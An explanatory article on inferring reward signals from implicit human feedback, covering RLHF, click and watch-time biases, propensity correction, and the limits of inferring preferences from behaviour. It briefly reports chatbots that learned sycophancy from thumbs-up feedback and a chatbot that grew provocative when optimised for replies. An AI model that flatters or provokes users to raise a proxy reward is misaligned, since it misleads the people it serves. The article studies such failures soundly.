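# Learning Reward Signals from Implicit Human Feedback, and the Risks

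## What implicit feedback is and why systems learn from it

Implicit feedback is behaviour recorded while people use a product normally and later treated as evidence of their preferences. For example, when a shopper buys three novels by the same author, the shop's software recommends a fourth without asking her anything. Explicit feedback is a judgement a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or a choice between two drafts. Search engines, recommender systems (software that picks which videos, songs or products to show), chatbots and coding assistants collect both kinds of feedback, and their developers use it to decide how the systems should behave.

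*Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, Kelly and Teevan's 2003 survey of research on search, sorted the behaviours by purpose. People examine a document, retain it (by printing or bookmarking), refer to it (by quoting or linking), annotate it, or write something from which software can guess their interests. The survey reported that implicit data required no effort from the user and accumulated quickly, but that researchers generally thought them less accurate than ratings.

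In practice, explicit and implicit feedback overlap. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of Chinese social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that many clicked, searched and skipped with the recommendation algorithm in mind. The paper describes a user who swipes quickly past videos she normally enjoys, hoping the feed will offer something different, but these skips look the same in the log as skips from boredom.

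### Preferences, proxies and rewards

To learn from such records, a system needs a number to increase, called the reward signal. For a video app, this might be minutes watched. Minutes watched is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters, as exam marks stand in for understanding. The reward signal can also be the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would prefer a given output. The system being trained is called the policy. It is a rule that chooses an action for each situation, such as which clip to show a particular viewer at a particular hour.

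Someone who tells a survey that she wants documentaries but plays sitcoms every night has a stated preference for documentaries and a revealed preference, the kind inferred from choices, for sitcoms. The revealed preference is not necessarily the true one. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, by Nathan Lambert, summarises two economists' arguments on this point. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people also have preferences about their preferences. For example, the sitcom viewer may wish that she wanted the documentaries.

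### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that computes the reward. That works well for a board game but badly for a household robot, because nobody can write a formula for being helpful around the house. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written rule with human judgements, in two steps.

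In the first step, people compare outputs. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, which is far easier than writing a good answer themselves. The developers then fit a reward model to the choices, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns two scores into a probability:

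P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points more, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged, and a score on its own does not measure quality.

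In the second step, the policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to be present. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), splitting the work this way lets developers train the reward model with standard methods for learning from labelled examples, test it in isolation, and then use it on outputs that nobody has judged.

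The drawback is that the reward model only estimates the person's choice, which was already a proxy for what they wanted. Lambert calls the reward model "a moving, noisy proxy". It compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's taste into one number, along with any effect the screen layout had on the annotator's choice.

The formula does not require a paid annotator. If a user sees two answers and copies one, a developer can record that as a win for the copied answer. Most products show only one answer at a time, so the log gives something closer to a yes or a no. In both cases, someone has to decide how to interpret the user's behaviour.

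### What common signals may mean

| Signal | What it may indicate | An innocent reason it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The item looked relevant or interesting | The headline promised more than the page held |
| Dwell time (time spent on an item) | The person found it worth reading or watching | The person left the screen on and fell asleep |
| Skip | Dislike or boredom | The person likes such items but wants some variety |
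| Copy | The text was useful enough to take away | The person pasted it without reading it |
| Regenerate (asking for another answer) | The first answer disappointed | The person wanted a second version to compare |
| Edit kept | The suggested code or wording works | The person kept it as a placeholder to rewrite later |
| Follow-up message | A correction suggests failure, thanks suggest success | A good answer made the person curious about something else |
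| Return visit | The product is worth using | The person's employer provides no other tool |
| Emoji | Pleasure or annoyance | The person meant it ironically, or ends every message that way |
| Thumbs-up | Satisfaction with the answer | The person was saying goodbye after a pleasant chat |

Researchers have studied dwell time longer than any other implicit signal. In a 1994 experiment that Kelly and Teevan describe, eight people read and rated every article in their newsgroups for six weeks, some 8,000 articles in all. They spent longer on the ones they found interesting. The best cut-off, 20 seconds, identified 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it identified were interesting. Saving and copying showed no relation to interest. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found a similar pattern with chatbots, where people comparing two answers tend to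 spend longer on the one they like. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues put the industry's usual threshold for a meaningful click at 30 seconds, but note that the right threshold depends on the page's topic, readability and length. They also cite laboratory studies of news reading and music listening in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on.

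People sometimes copy text without reading it carefully, although copying looks like stronger evidence of approval because the person has taken the text to use it. In a trip-planning task, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied too heavily on a chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. *Academ-AI* (2024), which collects apparent AI text in academic writing, found 58 publications containing the pasted words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. A system that treated every copy as approval could give the most weight to people who read the responses least carefully.

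Explicit feedback has problems too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from Meta, reports that users of the company's chatbots tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, but not to early clarifying questions, even useful ones. A model trained to predict this feedback reproduced the sycophancy (flattery at the expense of accuracy) already known from ChatGPT. Presentation also affects votes. A French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on the same 265 texts shown both ways. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once, and voters more often called the all-at-once version superficial or incorrect.

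Recommender logs also differ from chat logs in that their evidence is mostly positive. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender from television viewing records and stressed that such records contain no negative feedback. A viewer who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Watching something more often doesn't necessarily mean liking it more, since someone may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week. Repeated viewing is mostly useful for estimating how confident a developer can be that the viewer likes the programme at all. The evidence in chat logs leans negative, because people complain and rephrase when an answer fails but often just stop when it succeeds. Even these signals can be misread. One user in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) asked for summer-camp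 themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more again. The study classed the last message as a repeated attempt at the same request, but a user delighted with the previous 20 could have typed the same message.

### Why developers want it

Systems learn from implicit feedback mainly because there is much more of it than explicit feedback. Most people don't press a feedback button, because it doesn't help them finish their task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google programmers and an internal coding assistant. The programmers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. Classifying the sentiment of their next messages gave a positive or negative signal on about 8%, though the researchers had to add a step to remove pasted error logs, which the software kept mistaking for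 anger. The gap was wider at Tencent, where *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of 40,000 chat sessions, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones.

Implicit feedback is also cheaper to collect. Paid annotators need contracts, instructions and supervision, and Lambert's *Preference Data* puts the price of one of the smaller contracts for human comparisons at about $500,000. Behaviour logs accumulate as a by-product of running the service. They also come from people with real problems to solve, whereas annotators judge answers as a job, under instructions, and nobody is sure how well their judgements carry over to ordinary users.

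People who rate answers from Anthropic's chatbot Claude are self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) acknowledges about its own data, and they may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. *Working with AI* (2025) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Microsoft's Copilot to compare kinds of work, and added a second measure of success in case people doing some kinds of work are harsher critics. Developers may also miss the ratings they would most want. When *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave participants scenarios with potentially harmful answers, some at first passed over the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report the problem.

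Behavioural signals can predict whether users will return to a product better than ratings do. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Users left thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of reports, and clicks on links to papers better predicted who would come back, though coming back is itself a proxy. Collecting more clicks averages out random differences between users, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a tendency to click whatever is at the top of the page. Statisticians can correct part of this bias when they know how likely each person was to see each item.

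### From search logs to chatbots

Early search systems asked users to mark the documents they found relevant, and the recommenders of the early 1990s relied heavily on ratings and reviews, according to *Sequence-aware item recommendations for multiply repeated user-item interactions* (2023). Few people wanted the extra work, so researchers turned to reading times and clicks. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of people using a search engine and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Clicks were poor absolute judgments of a page but, on average, reasonably accurate as comparisons between results. Researchers in reinforcement learning took up comparisons separately. Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and by 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF to train language models.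 Work on chatbots then combined the two lines of research. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) measured how often users asked for another answer and how many returned after a given number of days, and in 2026 Hong and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,000 likes and dislikes from a working product.

### The feedback loop

In any product, learning from implicit feedback is a loop. The product records what people do. Developers, or a model they have trained, estimate a preference from the record. Training then optimises the policy against that estimate. The changed system shows people different things, which changes their behaviour and therefore the next round of data.

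How a system interprets user behavior can change what it learns to say. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained versions of a social chatbot on its old conversations, each with a different measure of a successful message. The version that counted any reply from the user as a success produced controversial messages most often, possibly because provocation draws a reply. A version that looked for joyful and longer replies cut the share of controversial messages to 8.5%, from 17% for the original bot. If a developer released the first version, users might well answer the provocations, and the new logs would then seem to confirm that people like to be provoked.

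## Estimating preference from clicks and viewing time

A behaviour log records nothing for most pairings of a user with an item. Hu and colleagues used data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes over four weeks, during which some 17,000 programmes aired. Of the roughly five billion possible pairings of a household with a programme, only 32 million, well under 1%, showed any viewing. Since the log contains no dislikes, a recommender has to learn what it can from the programmes each household didn't watch.

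### Preference and confidence

Hu and colleagues turned each record into two numbers. The first, p, is a guess at the preference: 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it watched none. The second, c, is the weight that the guess deserves:

c = 1 + α × r

Here r counts viewings, including partial ones, so a household that watched 70% of a film has r = 0.7. The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with r, and a value of 40 worked well. At that value, a programme the household never watched gets a weight of 1, one viewing raises it to 41, and two raise it to 81. Unwatched programmes stay in the data as weak evidence of indifference, which the habits of similar households can easily outweigh.

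The next step, matrix factorisation, finds those similarities. The model gives each household u a list of numbers, x_u, and each programme i a list of the same length, y_i. To predict whether the household will like the programme, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, written x_u · y_i. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, though one of them may end up tracking a taste for hospital documentaries. Training looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

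Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖²)

For each of the five billion pairings, the first sum squares the gap between the guess and the prediction and multiplies the result by the confidence, so a mistake about a programme the household watched once counts 41 times as much as an equal mistake about one it never watched. The second part penalises large numbers in the lists, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm holds the programme lists fixed while it computes the best household lists with an exact formula, then holds the household lists fixed and computes the programme lists the same way. About ten rounds are usually enough.

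Hu and colleagues tested the model by having it rank every programme for each household, then checking where the following week's viewing fell in the ranking, leaving out programmes the household had already watched. A random ranking would put the watched programmes 50% of the way down on average, and a ranking by popularity put them 16.5% of the way down. Factorising the raw viewing counts lowered the figure to 13.4%. Factorising the 0s and 1s lowered it to 10.5% without confidence weights and to 8.6% with them. All three versions used lists of 100 numbers, so the improvement came from interpreting the same log better.

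Some of that interpretation relied on guesses about how people watch television. A television left on all evening can look like hours of interest, so the researchers halved the weight of the third programme after a channel change and discounted the fifth almost entirely. Video recorders that taped one show for hours every day pushed some counts into the hundreds, so for this data set the researchers made confidence grow with the logarithm of the count.

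The method gives the same low confidence to every programme a household didn't watch. Hu and colleagues pointed out that a household may skip a programme because it airs on an obscure channel, because a favourite is on at the same time, or because nobody there is interested, and that each case might deserve its own weight. Set-top box data doesn't distinguish these cases. Search engine data is more informative because it includes each result's position on the page.

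### Position bias

People click a search result only if they see it and want it. They look at the top of the page more than the bottom, so high-ranked results collect clicks partly because of where they stand. This is position bias. In the simplest model, the two conditions multiply:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(click if seen)

The first factor is the propensity, the probability that a preference, if it exists, can show up in the data. Suppose 1,000 people run the same search, and the search engine puts page A at rank 1 and page B at rank 5. All of them see A, and one in five sees B.

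| Page | Clicks in 1,000 showings | Raw click rate | Propensity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rank 1) | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 ÷ 1.0 = 0.10 |
| B (rank 5) | 40 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.20 |

On raw clicks A looks more than twice as good as B. Among people who saw both, B is twice as popular as A.

This correction, inverse propensity weighting, comes from causal inference, where statisticians use it to draw conclusions from data that no experiment produced. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, applied it to training search engines on clicks. Let w be 1 if a searcher wants a given result and 0 if she doesn't. Let o be 1 if she looks at it and 0 if she doesn't, and let q be the propensity, the probability that o is 1. If she clicks exactly when she both looks and wants, then the click equals o × w. Dividing it by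 q and averaging over the chance that she looks gives

E[o × w / q] = q × w / q = w

The propensity cancels and leaves her preference. The estimate for any single search is crude, because it counts each click on B as five and everything else as zero, but it is correct on average. It also doesn't require guessing whether she disliked the results she didn't click or never saw them, since they count as zero either way.

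A training algorithm can use the same weights to compare rankings that no user has seen. Joachims and colleagues scored a ranking by adding up the positions of the results people wanted, so a lower total is better. They estimated this total by dividing each clicked result's position in the new ranking by its propensity in the old one, then summing over all clicks. In the example, putting A first and B second scores 100 × 1 + 40 × 2 ÷ 0.2 = 500. Putting B first scores 40 × 1 ÷ 0.2 + 100 × 2 = 400, so the algorithm learns to put B first. Without the propensities, the totals would be 180 and 240, and it would learn to keep A first.

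In simulations using search results rated by human judges, the ranker that ignored position bias stopped improving as the number of clicks grew. The corrected ranker kept improving until it came close to one trained directly on the human ratings. About a third of the simulated clicks were on results the judges had marked irrelevant. Such mistaken clicks add noise but on average don't change the order of rankings, as long as they are equally common at every rank and rarer than clicks on good results.

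That condition fails if people trust the search engine. A searcher who assumes the first result is the best may click it when she would have ignored the same page lower down. A's 100 clicks would then overstate its appeal even among people who saw it, and dividing by the propensity would not remove the excess. Joachims and colleagues suggested extending the model so that the chance that someone who looks at a result clicks it also depends on its rank.

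### Measuring who saw what

All of this depends on knowing the propensities. The search engine can estimate them by occasionally swapping the page it would have put first with the page at some other rank, then comparing how often people click the same page in the two places. Suppose page A gets 100 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1 and 20 at rank 5. The page hasn't changed, so the difference must come from its position, and people are a fifth as likely to look at rank 5 as at rank 1. Only the ratios between ranks matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change which ranking scores best.

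Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, covering the top 21 ranks. The lowest estimated propensity was about 0.12. They then trained two rankers on roughly 7,200 ordinary clicks, one with the correction and one without, and mixed their results on the same page to see which ranker's results people clicked. The corrected ranker beat the uncorrected one on 95 searches and lost on 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking on 87 searches and lost on 48. Swapping makes some people's results slightly worse, but only during the measurement, and the clicks used for training can come from normal pages.

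Small propensities make the estimates unstable. If only 1% of searchers saw page B, 1,000 showings would produce about two clicks, each counting as 100. One accidental click would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, and one missing click would lower it to 0.10. The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.05, each click would count as 20, and the estimate would vary much less, but it would average about 0.04 when the true figure is 0.20. When data is scarce, the added stability often justifies this bias. In the simulations with few clicks, the uncorrected ranker beat the corrected one, and clipping narrowed the gap. Setting a small propensity somewhat too high did little harm, but setting it too low could ruin the ranking because a handful of clicks then dominated the training.

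Reweighting cannot correct for an item with a propensity of zero, because a result that nobody saw has no clicks to reweight. Similarly, a chatbot's log contains no reactions to answers the chatbot never gave.

### Time on the page

Search engines also use dwell time, but the usual 30-second threshold for a satisfied visit can count unsatisfactory visits as satisfactory and miss satisfactory ones. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each error. Someone who searched for abdominal aortic aneurysm spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and human judges marked the visit as unsatisfactory. Someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parm left a page after 19 seconds, and the judges marked that visit as a success.

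Kim and colleagues replaced the single threshold with two curves for each kind of page, showing how long satisfied and unsatisfied visits last. They needed far more examples than judges could label, so they took 104,000 clicks from a commercial search engine and counted a visit as unsatisfied if the person then reworded the query. The satisfied curve rose above the unsatisfied one at about 160 seconds for easy pages, about 175 for moderately difficult pages, and after 200 for difficult pages. On moderately difficult pages, unsatisfied visits most often lasted around 30 seconds, which is also the conventional threshold for counting a visit as satisfied.

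These thresholds look very high partly because the researchers built a sample with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied clicks. In the searches that human judges reviewed, satisfied clicks outnumbered unsatisfied ones by nearly five to one. In ordinary traffic, a user who stayed on a page for well under 160 seconds would therefore be more likely than not to be satisfied. The labels were also inferred from behaviour and could be wrong, since someone may reword a query out of curiosity after finding what she wanted.

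A simpler correction compares each visit with others of its kind. If phone readers usually spend 30 seconds on a certain sort of article and desktop readers spend two minutes, a one-minute visit suggests more interest on a phone than on a desktop. A developer can take the logarithm of each dwell time, so that a few forgotten browser tabs don't distort the average too much, then subtract the mean for that device and article length and divide by the spread. The result measures how unusually long or short the visit was. This makes phone and desktop visits comparable, but it assumes that typical phone and desktop readers are equally interested in what they open.

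### Watch time and long videos

Starting in 2012, YouTube rebuilt its service around watch time instead of clicks, according to Fortune (2019), and a spokeswoman said the aim was to reduce clickbait. If a video has a misleading thumbnail, 5% of the people who see it might click and watch for 10 seconds, an average of half a second each time YouTube shows the video. An honest video that 1% click and watch for five minutes averages three seconds, so it scores higher on watch time despite getting fewer clicks.

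Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described the system that made this prediction. It used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks, with one change. Each clicked showing counted in training as many times as the seconds the person watched, and each unclicked showing counted once. A logistic regression learns odds, the weight of the yeses divided by the weight of the noes. With N showings, k clicks and watch times T, the odds become

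ΣT / (N − k) = (ΣT / N) ÷ (1 − k/N)

The term ΣT / N is the average watch time per showing, which YouTube wanted to estimate. The other term hardly matters when clicks are rare, and *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) reports a click rate of around 1% for YouTube. For example, if 1,000 showings lead to ten clicks and each click leads to 300 seconds of viewing, the odds are 3,000 ÷ 990 = 3.03, while the true average is 3 seconds. The method overestimates watch time when clicks are common. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* simulated people clicking half of what they saw, and the method predicted 12.6 seconds when the true average was 6.3.

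*SWaT* (2024) points out that click prediction does not work for short-video feeds because each video starts automatically, without a click. Every showing has a watch time, and *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) notes that this time can exceed the video's length if the log counts replays.

Watch time also favours long videos. If a viewer watches a 15-second joke to the end but gives up on a three-minute video after 40 seconds, the abandoned video still gets more watch time, and a system that maximises watch time learns to show her more videos like it. Dividing watch time by video length reverses the order, since she watched 100% of the joke and only 22% of the long video, but it creates the opposite bias. Almost anyone will finish a six-second clip, so a system that maximises completion favours very short ones.

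Most of the fixes resemble the correction for dwell time. *SWaT* describes a method that sorts videos into groups by length and predicts where each watch time will fall in its group's distribution, so that a three-minute video is compared with other three-minute videos. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) compares each watch time with the typical watch times for that viewer and for that video.

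### What YouTube Shorts predicts now

By 2026 YouTube no longer relied on a single measure of viewing time. In September of that year Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value", as the trade publication PPC Land reported. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. He said YouTube also uses clicks, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys, with weights that differ from person to person.

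*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. For each video it might show, the model predicts how long the viewer will watch, whether she will finish, skip, like, dislike or share it, and how she would answer a survey. The first of the model's two parts uses only the video's length, the circumstances of the session and how readily this viewer reacts to videos in general. The second uses all the available information but is trained to predict only what the first part missed. If someone watches a long video for a minute because people usually watch long videos for that long, the first part accounts for that minute and the video gets no credit for it.

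The second part reduces its evidence to three numbers: how much of the video the viewer is likely to watch, how likely she is to respond actively, and whether her response would be favourable. The ranking uses the first and third but not the likelihood of responding, because people press buttons both when they love a video and when they hate it.

The new model predicted watch time, likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing one on stored data, but predicted completion slightly worse. It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the old model had been exploiting the high completion rates of short clips. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the new model were simply worse at handling short clips. The stronger evidence for the new model is a 14-day A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users,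 in which YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues do not explain how YouTube calculates that measure.

Removing everything that length can predict also discards real enjoyment if viewers on the whole enjoy longer videos more. The log doesn't show whether the extra seconds reflect a real preference for long videos or just the additional time that any long video collects. Surveys might show the difference, but few people answer them and those who do are not typical. Earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite estimated satisfaction more accurately by modelling who was likely to respond, which is the same propensity problem that the search engine had.

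Maghakian and colleagues tried to avoid deciding in advance what any signal means. Their system learns to predict which item a person was shown, given who the person is and how she reacted. If a reaction makes one item more than twice as likely as it was before, the system infers that the person felt strongly about it, because people react to most items with the same indifference. The system can learn that one user skips what she hates while another skips almost everything, but not whether a strong reaction is good or bad. On an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, a version that distinguished only between satisfaction and its absence raised dislikes by about a third, compared with the hand-designed reward already in use. A version that also recognised dissatisfaction performed about as well as the hand-designed reward. It treated an explicit dislike as proof of dissatisfaction,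 and a few of these were enough for it to learn which reactions were bad.

### What would be clicked if seen

Each of these methods estimates how people would behave under fairer conditions. Page B's corrected rate of 0.20 means that one in five people who see B will click it. If B's headline promises a cure that the page doesn't contain, the correction still moves B to the top of the results, even though the arithmetic is right. More accurate propensities would only move it there more reliably. Similarly, Beaupré's disappointed viewer watches for longer than predicted from the video's length and her own habits, so on watch time alone a length-corrected model still counts her patience as interest.

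Hu and colleagues noted that their test measured how well the model predicted what people would watch, while the purpose of a recommender is to lead people to things they would not have found by themselves. They saw no way to measure that without in-depth user studies and surveys. The log also doesn't show whether what people click is good for them. To find out whether the people who clicked B were glad they did, a developer has to ask them.

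## Inferring a reward from choices, corrections and reactions

Correcting a log for position or video length shows what people would do under fairer conditions. To infer what they want, a developer also needs a theory of how wants lead to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a theory to work backwards from behaviour, such as a person's route across a room, to a reward that would explain it. Much of the work comes from robotics, where engineers want a machine to learn its owner's preferences from her everyday behaviour.

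### Behaviour as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for many kinds of behaviour. It treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and gives the probability that she picks option c:

P(c | r) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, meaning how much she values it, and the sum runs over every option c′ she could have picked. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0, she picks at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

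The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each reward function it considers possible, multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made this choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a streaming service has two equally likely hypotheses about a user. Either she values documentaries one point more than sitcoms, or she values sitcoms one point more. She picks a documentary. With β = 1, a documentary lover does this with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73, and a sitcom lover with probability 0.27. The service should now be 73% confident that she prefers documentaries. Its confidence depends heavily on β:

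| β | Confidence after one documentary | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

The top row covers choices that have nothing to do with preference. Strictly, β = 0 describes someone choosing by coin toss, while a person with a habit picks the same thing every time. Neither kind of choice helps the learner decide between the hypotheses, because it is equally likely under both. If the service assumes β = 1 and the user plays documentaries only because they come first in the menu, ten evenings will make it more than 99.99% confident that the user prefers documentaries, even though the choices are no evidence of that.

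### Pushes, off switches and tidy rooms

Some behaviour doesn't look like a choice between items. To fit it into the formula, Jeon and colleagues specify what else the person could have done and translate each option into something the robot can evaluate, usually a path it might take.

| Behaviour | What the person could have done | What the learner compares |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two clips of a robot | Picked either clip | The two clips |
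| Demonstrating a task | Done it any other way | The demonstration and all other paths |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Given any other push | The path this push leads to and the paths other pushes lead to |
| Switching the robot off | Left it alone | Stopping now and finishing the planned path |
| Leaving a room in some state | Left it in any other state | Histories that end in this state and histories that end in others |

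If a robot carries coffee over a laptop, its owner might push the arm aside. The robot then smoothly adjusts its whole path to pass through the new point and still end at the table. It treats the new path as one she prefers, and raises its estimate of how much she cares about keeping liquids away from electronics. Older methods changed the path but did not update the reward, so she would have had to push the arm again the next day.

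The robot can learn from its off switch in the same way. Suppose it thinks finishing its planned path is equally likely to be worth two points more than stopping or two points less. With β = 1, if she presses the switch, the robot becomes 88% confident that the plan was bad. If she is watching and leaves the switch alone, it becomes 88% confident that the plan was good. If she is asleep, her inaction is no more informative than a missing click on a search result that nobody saw.

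A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, even before it has seen anyone act there. If a carpet lies across one way to the door and has no footprints, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. This inference goes wrong if the carpet arrived that morning. In general, the learner has to guess which options people had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

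The formula also changes how a developer should read an explicit rating. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as "worse than the path I expected". On this reading, a thumbs-down for a chatbot depends partly on how good the user expected the chatbot to be, so two products with the same approval rate may differ a lot in quality.

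If the signals are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities to combine evidence from, for example, a demonstration and a later push on the robot's arm. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on, when little was known about the reward, and that comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. They also suggest treating a person's choice of signal as evidence. For example, someone who hits the off switch when she could have nudged the arm probably thinks the whole plan is bad.

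### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the formula, β and r appear only as a product, so a user with a reward gap of 2 and β = 1 behaves the same as one with a gap of 1 and β = 2. This is fairly harmless, since both prefer the same item. But a gap of 1 with β = 1 also produces the same behaviour as a gap of −1 with β = −1, which describes someone who prefers sitcoms but usually picks documentaries by mistake. No number of recorded evenings would let the service distinguish her from someone who prefers documentaries.

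Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains her biases and errors. An observer sees only her behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner. The same actions could therefore come from a person who wants nothing and whose planner happens to produce them, a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, or a perfectly irrational person who hates everything she does.

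Watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve some of the milder ambiguities that researchers already knew about. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

A preference for simple theories does not eliminate the three extreme explanations, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any program that describes the true pair can also compute the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the extreme pairs, so their programs are never much longer than the true pair's. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't be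 used to distinguish what the person wants from its opposite.

They go further and argue that the true pair probably takes a much longer program to describe than the extreme ones. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on wine. This claim is a conjecture with supporting arguments. The rest is a theorem, provided the programming language isn't contrived.

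People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must be relying on assumptions they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and give a poker hand as an example. Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob, who can beat her only with four tens, has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. To find out which she wants, an onlooker could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but would still be assuming that she doesn't play to win when she wants to lose.

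### The assumptions in use, and how they fail

The usual assumption, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula, is that people are rational apart from random noise. This rules out the extreme explanations by making β positive and constant across decisions. It works when errors are random, because they cancel out, but systematic errors do not cancel. Suppose someone wants to be asleep by midnight but keeps scrolling on nine nights out of ten. With β = 1, the reward gap that best explains the record is ln 9, or about 2.2 points in favour of scrolling. Another year of the same behaviour would make the learner more confident in this incorrect estimate.

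Researchers can instead model a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that assumes people plan only a few steps ahead, or overvalue the present, and estimates the strength of that bias together with the reward. If the midnight scroller has such a bias, the model could conclude that she wants to sleep. But it would wrongly conclude the same about a night owl who enjoys every minute. A third approach starts by assuming noisy rationality and adjusts its model of how the person plans to fit the data, though the result still depends on that starting assumption. All three approaches also assume that the person has one stable set of wants, which may not be true.

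These mistakes matter more once a system acts on the reward it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which a wrong model of human reward leads to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot with a wrong model of its user may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

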